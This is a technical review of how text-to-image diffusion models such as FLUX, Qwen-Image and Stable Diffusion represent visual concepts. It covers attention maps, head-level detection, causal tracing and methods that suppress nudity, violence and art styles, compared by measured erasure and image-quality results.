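# Finding and suppressing harmful visual concepts inside image diffusion models

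## How a diffusion model turns text into an image, and what a safety intervention must achieve

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, produces an image from a written description called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image remains. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, and the models can usually draw whatever the collections contain, including pornography, gore and other companies' cartoon characters.

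Concept erasure is any change to a model, or to its generation process, intended to stop it from producing a given concept. A company can also filter prompts and finished images, or clean the data before training. Researchers who work on the model's internals instead try to find where a concept such as nudity is represented in the numbers the model computes, and then detect or suppress it there.

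### From noise to image

The central component is the denoising network. Developers train it by adding a random amount of noise to an image and having the network predict that noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) measures the error as the average squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To generate an image, a sampling program feeds the trained network pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. Each pass through the network is a denoising step, and an image usually takes 1 to 50 steps.

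Newer models follow a simpler path between noise and image. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix the two in a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network predicts the velocity along this straight line, $\epsilon - x_0$, and generation follows the line backwards, which takes fewer steps than following a curved path.

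The image takes shape in a rough order. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about the final image from the internal numbers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. By step 6 of 28, it could often answer correctly even when the partial image was still blurry. Layout and lighting were readable early, while colors, textures and clothing became much easier to read at later steps. An intervention that starts late may therefore come after the composition is settled.

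Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and the decoder expands the grid back into pixels. If the compression shortens each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. All the denoising takes place on this grid, which requires much less computation than denoising the pixels, and the decoder runs once at the end.

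A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computing a vector for each. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. Its successor SDXL has two encoders of this type, and its denoising network has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 860 million in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, according to *SDXL* (2023). Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained on text alone, and Qwen-Image gets its text vectors from a vision-language model, according to *DiTailed* (2026).

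### Classifier-free guidance

A network that simply receives the prompt as an extra input tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampling program combines them:

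$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. Setting $w = 0$ gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Setting $w = 4$ gives five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. A larger $w$ makes individual images better but the set of images less varied. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the technique.

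A user or operator can turn guidance into a crude safety tool by replacing the blank prompt with a description of something unwanted. The same subtraction then pushes the image away from it. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the formula for such a negative prompt. Several erasure methods permanently train a version of this subtraction into the network.

### Two architectures

The older kind of denoising network is the U-Net, a convolutional network that Stable Diffusion 1 through SDXL use. In a U-Net, text enters through separate cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent image yields a query vector, and each text token yields a key vector and a value vector. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

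$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The match between a position's query and a token's key sets how much of that token's value flows into that position. Keys thus govern how much a word contributes, and values govern what it contributes. Other layers handle the relations between one part of the picture and another. For anyone who wants to remove a concept this is a convenient layout, because the words can only reach the picture through a known set of matrices.

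The newer kind is the diffusion transformer, or DiT. It cuts the latent image into small patches, typically 2 by 2, and treats each patch as a token, much like a word. Some early DiTs kept cross-attention, but most leading models now put text and image tokens into a single sequence, as *TIDE* (2026) describes. This arrangement is called joint attention, and it lets the text and image tokens change each other as they pass through the network.

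Models differ in how far they merge the processing of text and images. Esser and colleagues give text and image tokens separate weights and join them only for the attention operation. FLUX does this in its first 19 blocks and uses shared weights in the remaining 38. Z-Image, a six-billion-parameter model, processes both kinds of token in a single stream with shared weights.

### One prompt and four control points

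Suppose a company runs FLUX.1-dev, does not want it to draw weapons, and receives the prompt "a soldier holding a rifle in a wheat field". *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's dimensions for a 512 by 512 pixel image. The prompt fills part of a sequence of 512 text tokens, and the latent image adds 1,024 tokens in a 32 by 32 grid. The combined sequence passes through 57 blocks, each with 24 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). In the paper's setup, this repeats for 28 steps. The process has four control points for the concept "rifle". A control point is a part of the model's internals that someone can read or change to detect or suppress one concept.

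The earliest place to intervene is the text embedding, the set of vectors that the encoder computes before denoising begins. A safeguard can compare the vector for "rifle" with those of known weapon words and replace it. But a prompt for a soldier on guard duty may produce a rifle without naming one.

The attention maps come next. Each map is a table of how strongly each image position draws on each token. Each head produces one map per step, so 1,368 heads and 28 steps produce 38,304 maps for one picture. The column for "rifle" shows where the word affects the picture, and lowering the numbers in that column weakens the effect.

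An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token at one step. The activations of image tokens reflect what the picture will contain, however the prompt was worded. Researchers can look in them for a direction that represents weapons, or use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features.

Finally, the weights are the fixed numbers that training produced. They are the same for every prompt, so an edit to them needs no extra code during generation, but it also applies to prompts that have nothing to do with rifles.

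### Why older methods often fail on newer models

Researchers developed most erasure methods on U-Nets. Zhang and colleagues adapted several of them to FLUX.1-dev and ran 100 explicitly sexual prompts. After treatment with ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which retrains the network to steer away from a concept, a nudity detector still found 94.6% as many instances as in the untreated model's images. UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which rewrites weights with a direct formula, left 66.7%. These figures need some caution because the team that adapted the methods had a competing one, and the detector also counts bare feet and bellies. EraseAnything, a method built for FLUX, left 61.3%, barely better than the adapted UCE, so the difficulty evidently doesn't come only from using U-Net methods on a newer model.

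*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ESD and UCE target cross-attention layers, which FLUX does not have. In FLUX, image tokens draw on text tokens in one block of a joint attention map instead. Anyone adapting an older method must therefore choose which matrices to alter, and the choice seems to matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the key matrices for their version of ESD. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that swapping keys between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX changes little, while swapping values turns one animal into the other. Part of ESD's poor result may therefore come from retraining only the keys rather than from the method itself.

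Shared weights cause a worse problem, because the same matrices process both the word and the image, so training them to suppress the word damages the image. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, applied ESD and EraseAnything directly to Z-Image and got noise instead of pictures. When they restricted the changes to text tokens, the older methods could produce pictures, but some left the concept partly in place and UCE produced severe artifacts.

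The text encoder is another obstacle. Some methods need to know which words are close in meaning to the target, so that they can remove its synonyms or protect its neighbors. Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the nearest matches to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so searching over possible prompts takes a lot of computation. In *SafeRoPE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) add that retraining a model with more than ten billion parameters is computationally demanding. They also observe that unsafe images often result from combinations of words that no list of forbidden terms covers, which is a problem for U-Nets too.

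Some erasure methods carry over from U-Nets to newer models such as FLUX. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong results on FLUX for a weight-editing method that also works on U-Nets. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP text encoder, and the edited encoder works in FLUX without further training. Another method that edits the text encoder had little effect on FLUX, so leaving the denoising network unchanged does not guarantee success. *GEM* (2026) introduces an erasure method for the newer models and compares it with older ones on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. The comparison includes ESD and UCE but omits two other well-known methods, Receler and STEREO, because the methods or their existing code did not work on those models.

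### Which concepts, and whose definition of harm

Sexual content is the most common target. Zhang and colleagues also test blood, horror, weapons and drug use, as well as the styles of Picasso, van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. The work of three of those painters is long out of copyright, so the list is more a convenient test set than a reflection of legal concerns. Copyrighted characters are also frequent targets. *GrOCE* (2025) uses Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu.

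Whether any of these is harmful is a policy decision, not a technical fact. Zhang and colleagues say that "risky content" is whatever the party deploying the model defines as such in its policy. A medical publisher may need images of nudity, while the maker of a children's app may forbid toy guns. The deploying party must also settle borderline cases, such as the bare feet that the detector includes, before anyone can count successes.

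### Precision and durability

Two standards apply to every method, whatever the concept.

Precision is the degree to which an intervention affects only the target concept. A model that can no longer draw rifles should still draw soldiers, wheat and umbrellas. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested a range of erasure techniques and found that they also degrade concepts they were not meant to remove. Stronger suppression tends to make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues raised the strength of their method from 30 to 300, detections of sexual content fell from 63.1% to 29.7% of the untreated model's level, but harmless images differed more from the originals and matched their prompts less well.

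Durability is how well the suppression holds up under unusual prompts, further training and changes to the model. For example, Jiang and colleagues removed the Eiffel Tower from Z-Image's pictures by setting the attention to its name to zero, but the tower came back when they misspelled the name as "Eiffle".

How durable a safeguard must be depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, the operator runs the network on its own servers, and the user sends prompts and receives pictures. Zhang and colleagues assume this setting, where an adversary can try any wording but cannot alter the weights or switch off the defense. The operator can therefore use every control point, including those that require extra computation for each picture. The method from Zhang and colleagues raises the time per image from 5.8 to 8.2 seconds.

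Users who download a model's weights control how it generates images. Fan and colleagues note that users easily bypass the safety checkers that come with the standard software. Any other safeguard that exists as separate code is just as easy to bypass. Running such a model doesn't take special equipment either. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model produces an image in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

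A company can offer the same model through its own servers and as a download. Black Forest Labs did this in October 2026 with a new 5.6-billion-parameter FLUX model, and the release, announced in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), includes a base version meant for further training. On its servers, the company can watch activations and intervene at any step. In the downloaded copy, a safeguard must be built into the weights, and it must survive any further training the user does.

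## Reading attention to see which words shape which parts of the image

Attention maps are the most direct record of how a prompt shapes an image, since each map already links words to locations in it. Researchers first used them to show which parts of an image a word influences. They then looked for individual attention heads that respond to a concept, and in 2026 two teams used such heads to suppress harmful content in FLUX.

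### From a word to a map

In a U-Net's cross-attention layer, the attention map is $M = \text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})$, which is multiplied by the values to give the layer's attention output. Each row of the map corresponds to an image position and sums to one, so each entry is the share of that position's attention that goes to one token. A researcher can arrange the column for "rifle" as a grid of image positions to see where the word acts.

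A U-Net produces such a grid for every head, layer and step, and the grids differ in resolution. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced the standard way to combine them. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every grid to the size of the image and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde{F}_{i,j,\ell,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ is an enlarged grid, $k$ is the word, $i$ the layer, $j$ the denoising step and $\ell$ the head. To turn the result into an outline, the method keeps only the positions whose value is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum, such as 40%. Tang and colleagues rejected two more traditional approaches, computing gradients because it would take a separate backward pass for every pixel across all the steps, and changing the input because even minor changes produced a very different image.

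"What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention" tested the maps on images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from 200 prompts, half of them realistic and half with the nouns shuffled. The named objects were outlined by hand, and each map was scored by intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. With the 40% cutoff, DAAM averaged 60.7% on the realistic prompts and 58.3% on the shuffled ones. Marking the whole image as the object scores about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, scored about 71%. A DAAM map therefore covers the right object but matches its edges only loosely.

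Tang and colleagues found that descriptive adjectives draw attention from parts of the image far outside the object they describe. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. This matters for safety work because "nude" and "bloody" are adjectives, and weakening them could alter the background along with the body.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses DAAM as the baseline for attributing parts of an image to words, but cautions that attention maps are not ground-truth object masks.

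### The same map in joint attention

In FLUX, the equivalent of this map is one block of the joint attention map, which Zhang and colleagues divide into four parts:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} A^{cc} & A^{cx} \\ A^{xc} & A^{xx} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $c$ stands for text tokens and $x$ for image tokens. In the lower-left block, $A^{xc}$, the rows are image tokens and the columns are text tokens, so each column is again a word's map.

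However, attention values mean something slightly different in FLUX than in a U-Net. A U-Net divides each image position's attention among the text tokens only, while FLUX divides it among the text tokens and all the image tokens. At 512 by 512 pixels, each row of FLUX's attention matrix sums to one over 1,536 tokens, and most entries are close to zero.

These raw maps also cover only the words in the prompt. If FLUX draws a weapon that the prompt never mentions, there is no column for "weapon" to show where it is in the image. Adding the word to the prompt would create that column, but it would also change the image.

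### Sharper maps from attention outputs

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction. The user chooses some single-token words, such as "dragon" and "sky", and FLUX's text encoder turns each into a vector. These concept tokens pass through the network alongside the prompt tokens, using the same weights. They take in information from the image tokens and from one another, but the image and prompt tokens take in none from them, so adding them does not change the image.

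The method then compares attention outputs instead of attention weights. An attention output is the vector a token receives once the layer has added up the weighted values. For image outputs $o_x$ and concept outputs $o_c$, the map is

$$\phi = \text{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^{\top})$$

averaged over several layers. Each image position gets a score for each chosen word, depending on how well the two outputs match.

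On 4,276 photographs, each showing one main object, ConceptAttention reached an intersection over union of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for raw FLUX maps and 64.6% for DAAM on SDXL. Its lead grew on photographs with several kinds of object, where it scored 51.4%, raw FLUX maps 27.0% and DAAM 11.0%. Much of the gain comes from comparing tokens by their outputs. When Helbling and colleagues compared the same tokens by their value vectors instead, the score on the first set fell below 30%.

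This test provides only limited evidence about detecting harmful content. It used real photographs with noise added, not images that FLUX was generating. It also took the object's name as known and supplied a few background words. The softmax makes each position divide its score among the supplied words, even if none of them fits, so a map for "rifle" is better evidence of where a rifle would be than of whether there is one.

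In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard that uses examples instead of words to find nudity in attention outputs. They generated nude images, used a segmentation model to mark the unclothed areas, and stored the attention outputs at those positions. During a new generation, the method compares each image position with the stored examples, marks the close matches, and restricts the flow of attention around them. They report erasure rates of 91% for images made from text and 77% for edits of existing images.

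Their measurements also show that in FLUX.1-dev, a word's map is most informative in the first three steps, the only ones in which attention from image to text is prominent. After that, image tokens draw mainly on one another. In FLUX.1-Kontext, the editing version, image tokens instead draw heavily on the reference picture for most of the process. If a user supplies a nude photograph and asks for a necklace, no word in the request will have a map that reveals the nudity.

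### Which heads respond to a concept

DAAM weights every head equally. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied which heads matter for which concepts. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, and chose 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns, with ten example words for each.

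A concept's head relevance vector lists its point totals in 128 attention heads, rescaled to a standard size. The points were counted while the model generated 2,100 images. In every head at every step, one example word per concept was compared with the image positions, and the concept whose word matched them most strongly on average got a point.

To test whether the vectors were meaningful, they weakened heads one after another by multiplying their maps for the prompt's words by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to materials, the copper in a picture no longer looked like copper after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71. They confirmed the pattern with image-text similarity scores, using 30 to 150 images for each point on the curve. The team also used the vectors to cut misreadings of ambiguous words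 from 63.0% to 15.9%, by strengthening the heads for the intended meaning and weakening those for the unintended one.

Choosing heads can also sharpen a map, though the gain is small. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) built DAAM-style maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. On 100 animal pictures, these maps scored 77.7%, compared with 75.4% for DAAM, which uses all 128 heads, and 61.7% for the 30 least relevant heads. The lead over DAAM depends on using 30 heads, a number the team picked using the same pictures. With 20 heads, the best score was 74.4%, below DAAM's. The large gap between the most and least relevant heads is the more reliable result.

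### Attention head vectors in FLUX

Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to joint attention. For each text token $t$ and each head $k$ of FLUX.1-dev's 1,368, they define a sensitivity:

$$S_k(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{\,i\,\in\,\text{top 5\%}}\; A^{xc}_k[i,t]$$

The average covers only the 5% of image positions that attend most strongly to the token, about 51 of the 1,024. Averaging over the whole image would dilute the signal, because most objects fill only part of the frame. A token's attention head vector is the list of its 1,368 sensitivities.

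Sensitivity varies greatly between heads. In 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of object, the top 5% of heads, about 68 of them, held 78.2% of the total sensitivity to the object's name. On average, a head in this group was nearly 70 times as sensitive as one outside it. These figures are for ordinary object words, not harmful ones. For "nude", the team shows a map of the heads for one prompt. The sensitive heads in that map are also few, and most lie between the 6th and 27th blocks.

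The vectors also distinguish concepts. A classifier that gives each vector the label of its nearest neighbor picked the right object out of 100 in 98.7% of cases. Accuracy was close to 100% at the first denoising step and fell to about 94% by the last. The image is still pure noise at the first step, so any information about the object in the vector must come from the prompt. The high accuracy therefore shows that the vectors are a good guide to the words in the prompt, but not that they predict what the image will contain.

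### How the method scores and suppresses a token

The safeguard needs no training, but it needs two libraries of reference vectors. The safe library has one average vector for each of the 100 objects. The risk library has either one vector for nudity or four for blood, horror, weapons and drugs. Generation then proceeds as follows.

1. A preliminary pass through the network gives every text token an initial attention head vector.
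2. At each later step, the method measures the sensitivities again and blends them in, giving the new values a weight of 0.2 and the old ones 0.8.
3. It computes how similar the token's vector is to the nearest risky reference and subtracts its similarity to the nearest safe one. A positive result marks the token as risky.
4. It relaxes this rule in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to safe objects. In these heads, it multiplies the safe similarity by a factor $\beta$ below one before subtracting.
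5. In each head where the score $\Phi_k$ is positive, it lowers the token's attention logits, which are the raw matching scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde{M}_k^{xc} = M_k^{xc} - \alpha\cdot\max(0,\Phi_k)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 50. The method applies the subtraction only in the early and middle steps, when the vectors are easiest to tell apart.

A made-up example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose an ambiguous word such as "skin" has a similarity of 0.80 to the nudity reference and 0.85 to the nearest safe object. In most heads its score is −0.05, so the method leaves its weight unchanged. In a sensitive head with $\beta = 0.9$, the score becomes $0.80 - 0.9\times 0.85 = 0.035$. The method then subtracts $50 \times 0.035 = 1.75$ from the logits, which cuts the word's weight to about 17% of its original value before the softmax rescales the row. The word therefore loses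 influence only in the heads most tied to nudity.

### Results on FLUX and Qwen-Image

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with six others on their 100 explicitly sexual prompts. Three were ESD, UCE and EraseAnything. The other three were ANT, which retrains the model's path from noise to image; SAFREE, which filters the text embedding; and CASG, which redirects the latent image during generation. NudeNet, an automatic detector, counted exposed body parts. The table gives each count as a percentage of all detections in the untreated model's images. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how much treatment changes the look of harmless images, so lower is better.

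| Method | All parts | Female breasts | Buttocks | Armpits | Belly | Other | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated FLUX.1-dev | 100.0 | 40.5 | 15.3 | 18.0 | 25.2 | 0.9 | – |
| ESD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 12.6 | 15.3 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| SAFREE | 90.1 | 32.4 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| ANT | 82.9 | 26.1 | 9.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| CASG | 79.3 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
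| UCE | 66.7 | 24.3 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| EraseAnything | 61.3 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Attention head vectors | 45.9 | 18.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.07 |

The new method's headline figure is 45.9%, against 61.3% for the best rival. Bellies and armpits make up 43% of the original detections, and few policies would ban them. If only breasts and buttocks count, the new method still ranks first, but its lead is smaller. It leaves about 39% of the original detections, compared with 48% for EraseAnything and 60% for UCE.

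The sample is also small, since the percentages imply only 111 detections in the untreated images. The new method left 20 detections of female breasts and EraseAnything left 24, a difference that could plausibly disappear with other random seeds. The new method's advantage on harmless images is clearer, with an LPIPS of 0.07 against 0.28.

Three human raters broadly agreed with the detector. On a scale from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit), they rated the untreated images 3.70 on average, EraseAnything's 2.84 and the new method's 2.39. Many of the treated images evidently remained suggestive.

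The method's lead over competing methods is much larger for other kinds of harm. On 1,000 prompts, it cut images with blood to 33.4% of the number generated without it, horror to 52.3%, weapons to 35.2% and drugs to 22.7%. No competing method got below 75% in any of these categories.

On Qwen-Image, the method reduced detections to 38.0% of the untreated level. Detections of female breasts fell from 37.0% of the original total to 9.8%, buttocks from 14.1% to 4.3%, armpits from 16.3% to 6.5%, and bellies from 23.9% to 14.1%. Zhang and colleagues report no results for rival methods on this model, so the result shows that the approach transfers but not that it beats them.

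The method had the lowest rate of the seven internal methods on all four sets of prompts written to evade safeguards. But on one set, called RAB, a plain list of forbidden keywords did better, leaving 32.2% of the untreated level compared with the method's 69.2%. Those prompts string together explicit terms, which a list catches easily. On the other three sets, the keyword list blocked almost nothing, while the method left between 28.3% and 59.1%.

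### SafeRoPE

SafeRoPE, which Yang and colleagues also built for FLUX.1, acts on the queries and keys that an attention head uses to compute its map. FLUX rotates these vectors by an amount that depends on each token's position, a technique called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The team noticed that random changes to the text tokens' positions often disrupted nudity, violence and some artistic styles but left simpler content intact, so they set out to make targeted changes instead.

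For each head, they collect the query and key vectors that unsafe phrases produce. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of these vectors. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the risk score of a new vector $q$ is the share of its squared length that lies along them:

$$\text{risk}(q) = \frac{\lVert UU^{\top}q\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

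A score of 1 means the vector lies entirely within the unsafe directions, and 0 means it lies entirely outside them. A head counts as safety-critical if the proportion of vectors scoring above 0.7 is at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

In the heads that qualify, SafeRoPE splits each query and key into an unsafe part and a remainder, and rotates only the unsafe part. The rotation is larger when the risk score is higher. Training sets the rotations so that the network's predictions change as much as possible for unsafe prompts and as little as possible for ordinary captions. The model's original weights do not change.

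On I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, SafeRoPE lowered the share of unsafe images from 10.3% to 7.0%. On the team's own set, Unsafe-1K, the share fell from 38.8% to 15.4%. I2P is the better guide to unfamiliar prompts because the team also drew its training prompts from Unsafe-1K. The results depend heavily on how many directions count as unsafe. With ten, the rate on I2P was 11.1%, slightly worse than with no safeguard. With two, the rate on Unsafe-1K was still 34.0%.

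These percentages can't be compared with those for attention head vectors. Yang and colleagues counted only explicit body parts and reported the share of all images that were unsafe, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported how many detections remained, relative to the untreated model.

### From "attends to" to "causes"

Both methods assume that attention to a word helps produce the thing the word names, but the attention map alone does not establish this. A token's contribution to the image is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Testing the assumption requires intervening in the model and checking how the image changes.

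In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues set the attention to the word "nude" to zero in selected heads. This removed the nudity when applied to the most sensitive 5% of heads, but not when applied to the least sensitive 99%, even though only about 14 heads could still attend to the word. This is good evidence that the sensitive heads carried the concept in the example shown. However, the team presents the result as pictures and gives no success rate across prompts or seeds. The earlier weakening experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is better documented, but it tested harmless concepts in a U-Net.

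Attention is harder to interpret in some newer models because much of it can go to tokens that aren't part of the user's prompt. The vision-language model that encodes Qwen-Image's prompts takes conversations as input, so the software wraps each prompt in a chat template. Five template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of a reply, enter the denoising network with the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that 76% of the attention from image to text goes to these five tokens when prompts are short. In FLUX.2, which keeps 33 template tokens, the figure is 92%. With long prompts, averaging 82 tokens, the share in Qwen-Image drops to 29%, although each template token still receives about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

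The template tokens seem to acquire meaning inside the network. They hold almost nothing about the prompt when they enter it, so at first they look like ordinary attention sinks. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the typical image barely changed. They also ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying the heads that attend most to the prompt's words failed to produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads had been copied.

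They then traced how the meaning reaches the template tokens. Preventing these tokens from attending to the prompt left the apple intact, but preventing them from attending to the image destroyed it within two blocks. They propose that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block, the template tokens pick it up from the image in the second, and later blocks draw on the template tokens.

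This evidence is causal, but it does not completely isolate the template tokens, because copying each head also copied its image-token vectors. When the team swapped only the template tokens' vectors, the apple was disrupted but no banana appeared, so they conclude that the image tokens also hold part of the object's identity. The swaps used a single denoising step, in a version of the model trained to need only two, and the subjects were everyday objects.

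In a separate test with the full-length process, the team switched off the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt's words during the last 80% of the steps. Accuracy on a benchmark of object prompts fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%, but it fell to 51.3% when they switched off 288 random heads. At least in the later steps, a head's attention to a word is a poor guide to the head's importance.

Zhang and colleagues still suppressed nudity in Qwen-Image by reducing attention to risky tokens, possibly because of timing. Their method intervenes from the first steps, so it could weaken a concept before its meaning spreads to the image and template tokens. It also scores every text token, so it may have reduced attention to some template tokens too. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

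FLUX.1's text encoders use no chat template, so the finding does not affect the FLUX.1 results. It matters for monitoring newer models by tracking attention to the prompt's words. On short prompts, those words receive only 24% of the image-to-text attention in Qwen-Image and 8% in FLUX.2.

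## Finding the layers and denoising steps that carry a concept

To find which parts of a model produce a concept, researchers change one part at a time and check whether the concept disappears from the image or returns. This gives more direct evidence than measuring attention to the word for the concept. Some of these experiments have narrowed a concept to a few layers, such as the three neighboring layers of SDXL that control artistic style. However, tests on memorized images suggest that a small part of a model can control what appears in an image without being where the model stores it.

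### Causal tracing

Causal tracing came from research on language models, where it linked factual knowledge to a few neighboring layers in the middle of the network. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to Stable Diffusion. The method compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

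1. In the clean run, the model generates the image as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the image loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to bring it back. The team scored each layer $a$ by its indirect effect:

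$$\text{IE}(a) = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_a, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\right|$$

Here $x_a$ is the image with layer $a$ restored, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted image and $c$ is the original caption. The CLIP score measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a caption. Human raters' judgments of a small set of images determined the score above which a layer counted as causal.

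The team traced objects, styles, colors and actions, using 168 captions for objects and 560 for styles. In the CLIP text encoder, a single location, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, restored the image for all four. (A self-attention layer updates each token's representation using the other tokens in the sequence.) Editing that layer's weights removed styles and objects, but the same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not.

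In the U-Net, by contrast, many layers could restore a concept, and these layers differed from one kind of concept to another. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most of the important layers were not cross-attention layers, which surprised the team because the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

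This spread makes removal difficult. If several layers can each bring a concept back, removing it requires changing all of them.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) then tried causal tracing on SDXL and on DeepFloyd, a U-Net model with a T5 text encoder. Neither model had a single decisive location in its text encoder. The team found one only in models that use a CLIP encoder by itself, whereas SDXL combines two. About 5% of SDXL's U-Net layers could restore a concept, and none of DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

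### LocoGen

Basu and colleagues therefore reversed the experiment. Their method, LocoGen, looks for layers where removing the concept from the text input is enough to remove it from the image. Every cross-attention layer in a U-Net normally receives the same text embedding, but a researcher can give some layers a different one. The search has six steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
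2. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers.
3. Generate an image with the neutral prompt going to the window and the original prompt going to all other layers.
4. Compute the CLIP score between the image and the original prompt, and average it over the pairs.
5. Move the window along by one layer, repeat, and keep the position with the lowest average.
6. Start with $m = 1$ and widen the window only if no position brings the score below a set threshold.

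A network with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M - m + 1$ windows of $m$ adjacent layers. SDXL has 70 such layers, so there are 68 windows of three and 66 windows of five. Testing every window of one, two or three layers means testing $70 + 69 + 68 = 207$ candidates. If the layers did not have to be adjacent, there would be 54,740 sets of three and about 12 million sets of five. Requiring adjacent layers makes the search practical, but it can miss a concept that depends on scattered layers.

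In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 control style, and five starting at layer 15 control objects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers are enough for each, starting at layer 8 for style and layer 6 for objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from four models and confirmed the expected change 92.6% of the time.

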